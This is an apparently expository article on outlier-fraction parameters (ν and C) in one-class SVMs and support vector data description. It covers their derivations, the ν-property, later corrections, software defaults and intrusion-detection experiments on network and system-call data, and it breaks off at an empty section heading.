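# Outlier-fraction parameters in one-class SVMs and support vector data description

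## The detectors and the problem of contaminated training data

One-class support vector machines (one-class SVMs) and support vector data description (SVDD) are closely related methods of anomaly detection. Each fits a boundary around most of the examples in a set of normal behaviour and flags any later example that falls outside. Tax and Duin (1999) presented SVDD in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) presented the one-class SVM in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, and Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) published the full journal version, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*.

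Both methods allow some training examples to lie outside the boundary. In a one-class SVM, the user sets a number ν between 0 and 1 that caps the fraction left outside; in SVDD, a constant called C serves the same purpose. Clean training data is expensive, so a user who suspects that two per cent of the data is bad might set ν to 0.02 instead of cleaning it. How well this works depends on what the bad examples are and how they got into the data.

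### Learning from one class

Suppose a company wants to monitor its network for attacks. An ordinary classifier would need labeled examples of both normal and hostile traffic, but the company has few recorded attacks, and next year's will probably look different. It does have plenty of traffic, so its engineers record a week of connections, fit a boundary around them, and flag any later connection that falls outside it. Nobody has checked the recording for attacks, because a busy network produces millions of connections a week.

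Learning from examples of a single class is called one-class learning. One approach is to estimate how probable every possible connection is and flag the improbable ones. Schölkopf and colleagues chose an easier problem, citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle of never solving a more general problem than the one at hand. A monitor only needs a region that holds most of the normal traffic. Their algorithm starts with the share of training points that should fall inside the region and then looks for a region to match, whereas a statistician would normally pick a region first and count the points inside it. Many regions would match, and the algorithm picks one that is small in a sense that depends on how the user measures similarity.

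A detector trained this way can reject something normal (a false alarm) or accept something abnormal (a missed attack). Tax and Duin point out that the training data can be used to estimate only the false alarm rate. The engineers can leave out one training connection, refit the boundary, check whether the new boundary rejects the omitted connection, and repeat. To estimate the rate of missed attacks, they would have to assume something about what attacks look like.

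Contamination makes this blind spot worse. If the recording contains an attack, the check counts it as a normal connection, so a boundary that includes the attack gets a lower false-alarm estimate than one that excludes it.

### Similarity and feature space

Before fitting a detector, the engineers have to turn each connection into a feature vector, which here is a list of four numbers: the connection's duration, bytes sent, bytes received, and count of failed logins. Each connection is then a point in a four-dimensional space. No detector that uses only these numbers can identify an attack that has no effect on them.

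A kernel is a function that takes two feature vectors and returns a similarity score. The most important one here is the Gaussian kernel. It gives any connection a score of 1 with itself, and the score falls towards 0 as two connections move apart but is never negative. The user chooses a width that controls how fast the score falls. In Tax and Duin's version of the formula, two points one width apart score about 0.37, two widths apart about 0.02, and three widths apart about 0.0001. Beyond a few widths, all scores are so close to 0 that differences in distance hardly matter.

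Computing these scores amounts to representing each connection as an arrow from the origin in a second, much larger space, called the feature space, and taking the dot product of two arrows as the similarity of their connections. Under the Gaussian kernel, every connection scores 1 with itself, so every arrow has length 1 and the dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. Since no score is negative, that angle is never more than a right angle. It ranges from near zero for almost identical connections to nearly a right angle for very different ones.

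Fitting and testing need only the kernel scores, so neither requires calculating a point's position in the feature space. Using the feature space helps because a flat or spherical boundary there can correspond to a curved boundary in the space of the original feature vectors, or even to boundaries around several separate regions.

### A plane and a sphere

The one-class SVM uses a flat boundary. It finds a hyperplane (the equivalent of a line in two dimensions or a plane in three) that separates the training data from the origin and is as far from the origin as the data allows. The origin is a useful reference point because a connection that resembles nothing in the recorded week has an arrow nearly at right angles to all the training arrows. That arrow extends very little in their direction, so it ends up on the origin's side of the hyperplane.

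To test a new connection, the monitor computes its similarity to certain training connections, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. It flags the connection if the total is below a threshold. Schölkopf and colleagues showed that, with a Gaussian kernel, a hyperplane can separate all the points in any data set from the origin, because the vectors representing them in feature space have the same length and lie in the same orthant.

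SVDD finds the smallest sphere that holds all or most of the training data. The monitor flags a new connection when its distance from the centre exceeds the radius. Tax and Duin first define the sphere in the space of raw feature vectors, where its shape is very rigid, and then add a kernel to make the boundary flexible.

The two detectors are equivalent under the Gaussian kernel, as Schölkopf and colleagues note. This kernel maps every data point onto the surface of a ball of radius 1. A plane cuts a cap off that surface, and a suitable sphere covers exactly the same cap. With this kernel, what holds for one detector therefore mostly holds for the other.

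### Why a boundary around everything fails

A hard boundary must enclose every training point. Suppose the only feature is the number of kilobytes a connection uploads, and the training data contain 999 connections that upload between 0 and 10 and one that uploads 100. In one dimension a sphere is an interval, and the smallest interval that holds all the data runs from 0 to 100. An upload of 60 therefore passes as normal, although the training data contain nothing between 10 and 100. Tax and Duin give this sensitivity to the most remote points as their reason for letting some data stay outside the boundary.

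A Gaussian kernel of moderate width solves part of the problem. The monitor will flag an upload of 60 because it is unlike everything in the recording. But the stray point still strongly affects the boundary. Suppose 999 connections are almost identical and one has practically zero similarity to them. They form two spots in the feature space, and the smallest sphere around both has its centre halfway between them. The one connection therefore affects the centre as much as the other 999 combined. If it was an attack, the monitor will accept the same attack next time as readily as ordinary traffic.

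A soft boundary lets training points lie outside it, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the boundary (the slack). In the upload example, a soft boundary can leave out the connection at 100, incurring a penalty, and shrink back to the range from 0 to 10. The user controls the size of the penalty through ν, or C in SVDD.

The hard version came first, by more than thirty years. In 1963 Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner published a method of pattern recognition called the generalized portrait. *On a Class of Perceptrons* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1964) describes a learning machine built on it. The machine stores one vector, the portrait, for each pattern, and recognises an object when the object's dot product with the portrait exceeds a threshold. To learn the portrait, the machine searches for the direction that makes the lowest dot product among the pattern's training examples as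 high as possible. It then sets the threshold at that lowest value, so no training example of the pattern may fall below it.

When the machine failed to recognise an object, an operator entered an error signal, the object went into memory as a further training example, and the machine recalculated the portrait and threshold to fit. The procedure did not allow for the possibility that the example itself was bad. This was in keeping with the group's interests at the time. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount that in 1963 Vapnik, Chervonenkis and their colleague Lyudmila Dronfort were studying algorithms "with full memory", their name for algorithms that make no errors on the training set.

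Schölkopf and colleagues credit this early work as their main inspiration but find two shortcomings in it. It was limited to linear boundaries on the raw feature vectors, and it could not handle outliers. They suggest that these shortcomings together may have stopped research in this direction for more than three decades. They seem right about the technical problems, since a hyperplane often cannot separate raw data from the origin, and a method that allows no exceptions then has no solution.

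The suggestion is more of a guess as a historical claim. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves say that Vapnik's group soon moved on to separating two classes, and the machine that Vapnik and Chervonenkis described in a manuscript from February 1963 was already trained on examples of other patterns as well as the one it was learning. The group may simply have found separating classes a more interesting problem.

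### Three things called an outlier

People discussing these detectors tend to use "outlier" for any training point that falls outside the boundary or should. For the engineers with their week of traffic, the word covers three quite different things.

Some outliers are rare but normal. Suppose the quarterly backup ran on the Wednesday night of the recording. It is legitimate, but it is very large and resembles nothing else that week. A boundary that excludes it will raise a false alarm every quarter. Tax and Duin warned from the start that a softer boundary "may also remove valuable objects".

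Other outliers are accidental contamination, meaning abnormal points that nobody planted to mislead the monitor. For example, an infected laptop may have been probing its neighbours during the week of the recording, or a faulty sensor may have been logging nonsense. The true share of these points in the training data is the contamination fraction, written ε (epsilon). Unlike ν, which the user chooses, ε is a property of the data, and the user does not know its value if the recording is unchecked.

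These two kinds are hard to tell apart. Schölkopf and colleagues ran their detector on images of handwritten digits from a US postal data set, using a portion that researchers already suspected of containing badly cut-out and wrongly labelled images. They printed the 20 worst outliers and described most of them as difficult, being "either atypical or even mislabelled". The ranking therefore mixed odd handwriting, which is rare but normal, with clerical mistakes, which are contamination, and a person had to look at the images to distinguish them. The researchers had also added each digit's label to its feature vector as ten extra numbers, explaining that there would otherwise have been no hope of finding the mislabelled images. A wrongly labelled 7 can still be a normal image of a digit, so contamination shows up as an outlier only if the features carry some sign of it.

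Contaminating points can also cluster together. The infected laptop may have sent thousands of near-identical probes, and a similarity-based detector can find it hard to distinguish such a tight clump of attacks from a small but regular kind of normal traffic. The kernel width affects how the detector treats the clump. In one of Schölkopf and colleagues' two-dimensional toy examples, a few extra points in a corner had almost no influence on the boundary at a width of 0.5, but at a width of 0.1, with ν unchanged, the algorithm treated the same points as meaningful data.

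The third kind is poison, meaning training points that an adversary has placed to change what the detector accepts. An intruder who knows or guesses that the company is recording traffic to train a monitor can send connections for this purpose. Unlike accidental contamination, poison can be tailored to the detector. If far-off points are discarded, the intruder has no reason to send them and may prefer connections only slightly stranger than the usual ones. These connections can be harmless in themselves, so even an engineer who read through the recording might see nothing wrong.

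Neither of the two founding papers considers such an opponent. Tax and Duin wrote about noise in remote objects. The statistical guarantees in Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the training points are independent draws from one distribution, and they limit the chance that a new draw from the same distribution falls outside the estimated region by more than a margin. Rare normal traffic fits that assumption well. Accidental contamination fits it awkwardly because the distribution then includes the attacks. The guarantee then concerns how rarely the monitor rejects traffic drawn from the whole mixture, which is not what the engineers wanted to know. An intruder who chooses each connection based on the rest of the data violates the independence assumption.

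The engineers have one number to set, the outlier fraction. They want the boundary to include the quarterly backup, exclude the infected laptop, and remain effective against an intruder who may know the fraction. Can setting this number achieve all three?

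## How ν and C set the fraction of rejected training points (1999–2004)

In both detectors, ν or C sets the penalty for each unit of slack, which measures how far a training point falls outside the boundary. Less obviously, this penalty on distance also limits how many points can fall outside. A short proof shows that setting ν to 0.02 rejects at most 2% of the training points.

### The one-class SVM's optimization problem

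Let ℓ be the number of training points, x₁ to x_ℓ the points themselves, and Φ(xᵢ) the arrow that represents xᵢ in the feature space. Schölkopf and colleagues choose a vector w, a number ρ and a slack ξᵢ for each training point so as to

minimize ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and so fixes its orientation. The score of point i is the dot product w·Φ(xᵢ), and the detector accepts the point if its score is at least the threshold ρ and rejects it otherwise. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which a rejected training point's score falls below ρ, and it is zero for accepted points. The margin is the hyperplane's distance from the origin, which equals ρ divided by ‖w‖, the length of w.

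Without any slack, minimizing ½‖w‖² − ρ pushes the hyperplane as far from the origin as the data allows. Let m be the margin, so that ρ = m‖w‖ and the objective is ½‖w‖² − m‖w‖. Scaling w and ρ by the same positive factor doesn't move the hyperplane, so ‖w‖ can vary while m stays fixed. The objective is lowest when ‖w‖ = m, where it equals −½m², which falls as the margin grows.

Holding w fixed and moving only the threshold ρ shows what ν does. Suppose k training points score below ρ. Raising ρ by a small amount δ lowers the last term of the objective by δ, but it also adds δ to the slack of each of those k points, which raises the objective by δ/(νℓ) per point. The net change is δ(k/(νℓ) − 1), so raising ρ reduces the objective while k is smaller than νℓ, and lowering ρ reduces it once k is larger. The objective is therefore smallest when a fraction ν of the scores lies below ρ. With 1,000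 connections and ν = 0.02, 20 connections fall below the threshold, or fewer if several tie at it. Ties are common because the best w tends to leave several points exactly on the hyperplane.

This argument does not depend on how far the 20 connections miss the threshold. The penalty is linear in the slack, so a small shift of the threshold changes the penalty by the same amount for each one.

### The dual problem

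The full proof uses a second form of the same problem, the dual, which is also the form that solvers work with. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: αᵢ ≥ 0 to the constraint on the score of point i, and βᵢ ≥ 0 to the constraint that its slack is not negative. Subtracting the constraints, each times its multiplier, from the objective gives

L = ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ.

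At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are all zero. The three conditions read:

- for w: w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ)
- for ρ: Σᵢ αᵢ = 1
- for ξᵢ: αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νℓ), and hence αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ), because βᵢ cannot be negative

The vector w is a weighted average of the training vectors, where point i has dual weight αᵢ. The dual weights sum to 1, and none exceeds 1/(νℓ). A support vector is a point whose dual weight is above zero.

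Complementary slackness also links a point's weight to its position, because a multiplier can be positive only when its constraint holds with equality. A rejected point has positive slack, so its βᵢ must be zero, and by the third condition its weight is exactly 1/(νℓ). A point strictly above the threshold has zero weight. Points exactly on the hyperplane can have any weight from zero to 1/(νℓ).

Substituting these results back into L removes w, ρ and the slacks, and leaves a problem in the weights alone:

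minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ) for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Here k is the kernel. The double sum is the squared length of w, so the solver finds the shortest weighted average of the training arrows in which no arrow's weight exceeds the limit. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Schölkopf and colleagues solved it by adjusting the weights of two training points at a time. ρ is then the score of any training point whose weight lies strictly between zero and the limit. The score of a new connection x is the weighted total of similarities, Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x).

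### The ν-property

Two bounds follow at once. Every rejected training point has a weight of exactly 1/(νℓ), and all the weights together sum to 1, so there is room for at most νℓ rejected points. Every support vector has a weight of at most 1/(νℓ), so it takes at least νℓ support vectors to reach a sum of 1. In fractions of the training set:

fraction rejected ≤ ν ≤ fraction of support vectors.

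For the engineers with 1,000 connections and ν = 0.02, the detector can reject at most 20 training connections, and the largest possible weight is 0.05. Suppose the fitted detector rejects 12 connections. Their combined weight is 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 must fall on at least eight connections that lie exactly on the hyperplane.

Schölkopf and colleagues state that the property holds if ρ is not zero. The Gaussian kernel always meets this condition because its similarities are all positive. The training scores are therefore positive, and so is the threshold ρ, which lies among them.

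*OneClassSVM*, a reference page for the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example of a one-class SVM trained on the numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1 with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.5. The budget νℓ is 2.5 points, and the largest permitted weight is 0.4. The fitted detector rejects 0 and 1 and accepts the other three. Working back from the printed scores gives a weight of 0.4 for each rejected point, 0.2 for the point at 0.44, which is exactly on the boundary, and zero for the points at 0.45 and 0.46. The detector therefore rejects 40 per cent of the training points, and 60 per cent are support vectors, with ν between these two fractions.

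The two fractions differ only by support vectors that lie exactly on the boundary. If these become a negligible share as the training set grows, both fractions must converge on ν. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that this happens, with probability 1, under three conditions:

- the training points are independent draws from one distribution
- the distribution has no discrete components, meaning that no exact value has a positive probability of turning up
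- the kernel is analytic (very smooth) and not constant, as the Gaussian kernel is

Network traffic violates the condition on discrete components because byte counts and failed logins are whole numbers, and automated programs send the same request repeatedly. If all 1,000 connections in the recording had the same feature vector, the hyperplane would pass through all of them and the detector would reject none, whatever the value of ν. The two bounds would still hold, since their proof does not depend on where the data came from.

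The upper bound can force the detector to accept repeated points that the user wants it to reject. If the recording contains 30 identical probes and the detector can reject at most 20 points, it must accept all 30, because identical points get identical scores.

### What ν promises for new data

Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that the soft boundary gave them "a direct handle on the fraction of outliers". This is fair for the training set if "outliers" means the points that the detector rejects. The proof covers only the number of rejected points, so a detector allowed to reject 20 could reject 20 attacks, 20 odd but legitimate transfers, or some of each.

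In the abstract of their conference paper, Schölkopf and colleagues seek a region that a new point falls outside with probability equal to ν, but in the abstract of their technical report that probability is only "bounded by" ν. The ν-property establishes neither for a finite training set, because it concerns only the points used for fitting.

Schölkopf and colleagues' separate bound for new points tightens with more training points and loosens with more total slack or a more flexible boundary. It assumes that the user fixed a certain reference level before seeing ρ. They left the more natural case, where the level is a fraction of the fitted ρ, to later work. They called it premature to give specific advice based on the bound, but concluded that a detector meant for new data should use a threshold somewhat lower than ρ.

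As ν approaches 0, the limit on the weights rises until it has no effect, and the method becomes the hard-boundary version. Low values of ν therefore give a boundary that depends on the most unusual training points. As ν approaches 1, the limit falls to 1/ℓ, and the weights can sum to 1 only if they are all equal. A connection's score is then its average similarity to the whole recording. With a suitably scaled Gaussian kernel, this average is a Parzen windows estimate, a classical way of estimating a probability density by placing a small bump on every data point and adding the bumps up. High values of ν therefore give something close to a density estimate with a cut-off.

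### The same limit in SVDD

SVDD reaches the same bounds with a sphere. Tax and Duin, whose fuller account of the method appeared in 2004, choose a centre a, a radius R and slacks ξᵢ so as to

minimize R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

A point's slack is now the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds the squared radius. The same derivation as before shows that the centre is a weighted average of the training points' feature vectors, a = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), with weights that sum to 1 and do not exceed C. Each point outside the sphere has a weight of exactly C, so at most 1/C points can lie outside. Setting C = 1/(νℓ) makes this limit νℓ points, as before.

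Tax and Duin turned the bound into a rule for users who can guess how many outliers to expect:

C ≤ 1/(N × expected fraction of outliers),

where N is their symbol for the number of training points. For 1,000 connections and an expected two per cent, C should be at most 0.05. The rule sets a ceiling on C because a higher value would leave too little room. At C = 0.1 only ten connections could lie outside the sphere, and at least ten of the 20 expected outliers would have to be inside or on its surface. The rule makes room for the expected number of outliers, but it gives no assurance that outliers will be the points that occupy the room.

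C is also easier to misuse than ν, because its meaning depends on the size of the training set. If the engineers record 2,000 connections instead of 1,000 and leave C at 0.05, the limit on rejected connections is still 20, which is now one per cent of the data. With a fixed ν, the limit would have doubled.

The dual problem for SVDD is to

maximize Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C for every i, and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

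Under the Gaussian kernel, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum equals the sum of the weights, which is fixed at 1 and doesn't affect the solution. SVDD therefore only has to minimise the double sum, and with C = 1/(νℓ) this is the dual problem of the one-class SVM. Both methods find the same weights, so SVDD's centre a is the same vector as the one-class SVM's w.

The two tests for a new connection also agree. The connection's squared distance from the centre, 1 − 2a·Φ(x) + ‖a‖², is at most R² exactly when its score a·Φ(x) is at least (1 + ‖a‖² − R²)/2, which equals the one-class SVM's ρ.

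The argument works for any kernel that gives every point the same similarity to itself. It fails for the plain dot product because the raw feature vectors differ in length. With that kernel, a sphere rejects points that are too far out in any direction, while a hyperplane accepts every point on the side away from the origin, however distant.

### Corrections to the theory of SVDD

Chang, Lee and Lin wrote *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* to close several gaps in the derivation of SVDD, some of which had already caused trouble for people using the group's SVDD tools. Lin also co-wrote LIBSVM, the library on which scikit-learn bases its one-class SVM.

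One gap is that the problem Tax and Duin started from is not convex in R. Treating the squared radius as the variable and requiring it to be at least zero fixes this. Chang and colleagues credit the fix to a 2007 technical report by Chien-Chung Chang, Hsi-Chen Tsai and Yuh-Jye Lee.

The bound on rejected points relies on complementary slackness, which is certain to hold only if the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value, a property known as strong duality. This is easy to verify for the one-class SVM because all its constraints are linear, but SVDD has nonlinear constraints, and nobody had checked whether strong duality held there. Chang and colleagues used a standard test, which requires one candidate solution that strictly satisfies every nonlinear constraint. They placed the centre at the origin, set the radius to 1 and gave every point a slack larger than it needed.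 Such a solution exists for any data set, so strong duality holds for SVDD and the bound is valid.

Their paper also shows that the optimal sphere has zero radius when C is below 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of training points. Tax and Duin had ignored this possibility, although their derivation shows only that the weights sum to 1 or the radius is zero. Reducing the squared radius by δ lowers the radius term of the objective by δ and raises the slack term by at most Cℓδ, which is less than δ even if every point is outside. A smaller radius therefore always gives a lower objective, and the sphere shrinks to a point at the unweighted average of the training vectors. The resulting detector rejects any connection that does not coincide with that average.

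The dual problem has no solution in this range, because ℓ weights of less than 1/ℓ each cannot sum to 1. Chang and colleagues report that users of their software encounter this failure. The range corresponds to ν above 1, which the one-class SVM does not permit.

At the other end, any C above 1 gives the hard sphere, because the budget 1/C is then less than one point. For 1,000 connections, all the useful values of C lie between 0.001 and 1, and the lower limit changes with the size of the data set.

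The centre of the sphere is always unique, but the radius may not be. Chang and colleagues give an example with four training points on a line, at 1, −1, 2 and −2, and C = ½, which corresponds to ν = 0.5. The centre is 0. With a squared radius of 1, the points at 2 and −2 are outside with a slack of 3 each, and the objective is 1 + ½(3 + 3) = 4. With a squared radius of 4, no point is outside and the objective is also 4, as it is for any squared radius in between. The same data and ν can therefore lead to rejecting half of the points or none. Chang and colleagues adopt LIBSVM's practical rule of taking the middle of the interval, 2.5, which rejects two points. Such a tie can occur only when νn is a whole number, where n is the number of training points, because it requires every weight to be either zero or C.

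Chang and colleagues also studied a version of SVDD that penalizes the square of the slack, a common alternative in other support vector machines. Its solution is unique, including the radius. But the weights no longer have an upper limit, and a point outside the sphere gets a weight proportional to its slack. The counting argument relies on that limit, so the ν-property depends on the penalty being linear, and with the squared penalty C doesn't correspond to any number of points.

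### The resistance proposition

The ν-property limits how many training points the detector rejects. The founding papers have one formal result on whether the rejected points still affect the boundary, which Schölkopf and colleagues call a robustness result: "Local movements of outliers parallel to w do not change the hyperplane."

This follows from the formula for w. Suppose a rejected point has weight α and its arrow moves by δw, a small multiple of w. The weighted average w then changes by αδw, so it becomes slightly longer or shorter but keeps its direction. The scores of all the other training points and the threshold change by the same factor, so the hyperplane stays where it was. "Local" means that the movement must be small enough for the point to remain rejected, because otherwise its weight may no longer be at the limit.

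The result applies only to a point that the detector already rejects, and only to movement along a single line in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Movement in any other direction can tilt the hyperplane. The result also does not address what happens if the point is removed, so the point may still strongly influence the hyperplane.

With the Gaussian kernel, no change to a data point can produce the movement that the proposition describes. All the feature vectors lie on a sphere, and a line through one of them parallel to w meets the sphere at only one other point, where the dot product with w would be negative. Gaussian kernel values are never negative, so no data point maps there. The proposition does apply usefully to the plain dot product, where a point can move in any direction. For the kernel that Schölkopf and colleagues used in their own experiments, it offers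 no protection against any change that an intruder or a faulty sensor could make to the data.

### Experiments on toy data and digits

The published experiments illustrate the ν-property and show how loose its bounds can be. In the two-dimensional toy problems, Schölkopf and colleagues used the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), where c sets the width. They varied c and ν and recorded the fraction of rejected points, the fraction of support vectors and the margin for each setting.

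| Toy data | ν | Kernel width c | Rejected | Support vectors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 54% | 0.84 |
| Second problem, with a group in the corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Second problem | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Second problem | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38% | 65% | 0.48 |

In every row, ν lies between the two fractions, as it must. At ν = 0.5 and a width of 0.5, the corner group hardly matters because the detector may reject up to half of the data, including those few points. Lowering ν to 0.1 at the same width reduces that limit to a tenth of the data, and the points, in the caption's words, "cannot be ignored anymore". The hyperplane moves closer to the origin and the accepted region grows.

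In the row for ν = 0.1, the detector rejected only 3 per cent of the points, well below the 10 per cent limit. Another 21 per cent were support vectors on the boundary. The asymptotic equality between ν and the rejected fraction is of little help with a sample of this size, so a user who sets ν to the suspected share of bad data may well reject much less than that.

The search for mislabelled digits in the US postal data used 2,007 training images and set ν to 5 per cent, so at most 100 images could be rejected. Training took 36 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium II. The 20 images shown in the paper were those with the worst scores, so the experiment tested the ranking more than ν. Someone looking for wrong labels could have worked down the same list with any cut-off.

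In the journal version, Schölkopf and colleagues trained a detector only on images of zeros from the postal data, then tested it on new images of zeros and other digits. With ν at 50 per cent, the detector accepted 44 per cent of the test zeros and none of the other digits. With ν at 5 per cent, it accepted 91 per cent of the zeros, but also 7 per cent of the other digits.

As expected, a smaller ν gives a larger region, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The false alarm rate was higher than ν in both cases. The detector rejected 56 per cent of new zeros at ν = 50 per cent, and 9 per cent at ν = 5 per cent. Some of the excess may come from the suspect images in this portion of the data, but one would also expect it from a bound that covers only the training points. The excess supports the advice to lower the threshold for new data.

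Here ν set the sensitivity of a detector trained on examples of the right class. Neither digit experiment added a known number of images from outside the class to the training set to test whether a matching ν would exclude them. The evidence that setting ν could replace cleaning the data was therefore limited to the proof about numbers of points, the toy-data figure and a list of odd-looking digits. None of these measures how well a detector trained on contaminated data detects new examples of the same contamination.

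### The default in current software

Most people who use a one-class SVM today call a library function without deriving ν, and the library supplies a default if they don't set a value. In scikit-learn the default is 0.5, as it was in version 0.6.0, according to the documentation page *scikits.learn.svm.OneClassSVM*, written under the package's older name. The documentation for both versions correctly describes ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors.

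At the default ν = 0.5, the engineers' monitor could treat up to 500 of their 1,000 recorded connections as abnormal. If the traffic were varied enough for the rejected fraction to come close to ν, the monitor would flag about half of the legitimate connections in the following week. That would make it unusable, so 0.5 makes sense only as a placeholder, and a user who keeps it is making a drastic assumption about the data, probably without noticing.

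The scikit-learn user guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection* defines ν as the probability that a new, regular observation falls outside the boundary, which is a false alarm rate. Tax and Duin's rule instead equates ν with the expected share of outliers in the training data. Suppose one company has clean data, another has ten per cent contamination, and both want a false alarm rate of one per cent. Both would set ν to 0.01 under the guide's definition, but the company with contaminated data would need at least 0.1 under Tax and Duin's rule.

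The guide's classification favours the false alarm reading. It places the one-class SVM under novelty detection, where the training data contains no outliers, rather than outlier detection, where it does. For contaminated data, it describes the method as "known to be sensitive to outliers" and as needing ν to be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning requires a way to compare settings, and engineers with an unlabeled recording have no known attacks to test against.

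## Tests on unlabeled network traffic (2002–2004)

Intrusion detection seemed an ideal use for ν because clean training traffic is hard to get. Laskov, Schäfer and Kotenko (2004) write in *Intrusion detection in unlabeled data with quarter-sphere Support Vector Machines* that verifying that a recording contains no attacks is extremely tedious, and infeasible for large samples.

In *A Geometric Framework for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Eskin, Arnold and colleagues (2002) proposed algorithms that take recorded, unlabeled traffic, without first removing the attacks, and pick out the points in sparse regions of a feature space. *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000), a bachelor's thesis at Columbia University, had already described a system that needed no labeled training data. Eskin and colleagues tested clustering, a method based on distances to the nearest neighbours,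 and a one-class SVM.

The same five researchers give the details in a patent, *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework* (2016). It describes ν as corresponding to "the ratio of expected anomalies in the data set", which is how Tax and Duin's rule treats C. It also reports that 72 hours of monitoring at one network operations centre produced 23 gigabytes of data.

### Rare and different

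The approach assumes that normal connections vastly outnumber attacks and that attacks are qualitatively different from normal connections. If both assumptions hold, an attack has few neighbours in the feature space and shows up as an outlier.

Eskin and colleagues describe two attacks, each of which breaks one of the assumptions. A SYN flood, in which an attacker overwhelms a server with requests to open connections, breaks the first. These requests can be as numerous as the normal connections, so the region they occupy may be just as dense. A malicious authorized user breaks the second, because the user's connections look legitimate and land among the normal ones.

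Raising ν solves neither problem. It lets the detector reject more points, but the flood still forms a dense cluster and the insider's connections still lie close to everyone else's. Eskin and colleagues suggest adding features, such as the history of visits from the addresses in the flood or the hours when the insider usually works.

### From traffic to distances

The tests on network traffic used the KDD Cup 1999 data, a public set of about 4.9 million connection records from a simulated military network. Each record has 41 features and a label that marks it as normal or as one of 24 types of attack. The detectors were not given the labels, which were used to measure performance.

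The features have very different scales. Eskin and colleagues give the example of two records, (1, 3000, 2) and (1, 4000, 3). The squared distance between them is 1,000,001, and the second feature accounts for all but 1 of it. They therefore replaced each numerical value with the number of standard deviations separating it from the feature's mean. For a categorical feature, such as the protocol, they used one coordinate per possible value. They calculated the mean and standard deviation from the data, so any attacks in the data influenced both.

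Their other data set consisted of system call traces, which list the requests a running program makes to the operating system. For these they used a spectrum kernel, which counts how often each short sequence of calls occurs in a trace. Two traces are close together if they share many sequences. They used sequences of four calls, and with 26 possible calls there are 26⁴ = 456,976 such sequences.

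### Detection rates on the KDD data

Laskov and colleagues estimated that attacks make up about 75 per cent of the connections in the KDD data. Its creators simulated many attacks over a background of normal activity to provide enough examples for methods that learn from labels. Eskin and colleagues removed most of the attacks, leaving them at 1 to 1.5 per cent of the data, which they considered more realistic. This required the labels, so a company with an unlabeled recording could not remove attacks in the same way to satisfy the first assumption.

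For the one-class SVM, they set ν to 0.01, close to the true share of attacks, and used a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 12. They then varied the detection threshold and recorded the share of attacks detected and the share of normal connections wrongly flagged. Plotting one against the other gives a ROC curve, which shows how well the detector ranks attacks above normal traffic. The last two columns of the table below apply these rates to 10,000 connections, including 100 attacks.

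| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 98 | 990 |
| 6% | 91% | 91 | 594 |
| 4% | 67% | 67 | 396 |
| 3% | 5% | 5 | 297 |

At the highest detection rate, about one alarm in eleven is a real attack. The sharp drop at the bottom of the table is more relevant to ν. The 302 connections ranked most anomalous include only five attacks, so almost 300 normal connections rank as more anomalous than nearly all the attacks.

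With ν = 0.01, the detector may reject at most 100 of 10,000 training points, which equals the number of attacks. If it ranked its training data in the same way, nearly all the rejected points would be normal connections. At most five would be attacks, and at least 95 attacks would be inside or on the boundary.

The three algorithms tested by Eskin and colleagues performed about equally well at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, where clustering detected 93 per cent of attacks. At low false alarm rates clustering was far better, detecting 66 per cent of attacks at a rate of 2 per cent, although Eskin and colleagues judged the three about equal. They attributed the missed attacks to some types falling in the same region of the feature space as normal data.

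### Perfect results on system calls

On the system call traces, each of the three algorithms had a threshold at which it flagged at least one trace from every attack and no normal traces. The test covered only three attacks on each of two programs, ps and eject.

The one-class SVM's ν was 0.05 here, which bore little relation to the share of attacks. For eject, there were six intrusion traces and seven normal ones. Even if the detector trained on all 13, a ν of 0.05 would allow only 0.65 of a trace outside the boundary, so no whole trace could fall there. For ps, 21 of the 229 traces were intrusions, but at most 11 traces could fall outside the boundary.

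The ranking was perfect even though attacks on eject were not rare, probably because of the choice of features. Eskin and colleagues suggest looking at what the feature space encodes, and an attacked program presumably makes sequences of calls that it never makes in normal use. When the features separate attacks this cleanly, a badly wrong ν may not harm the ranking, but the fitted boundary would still have accepted every eject trace used in training.

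### The quarter-sphere detector

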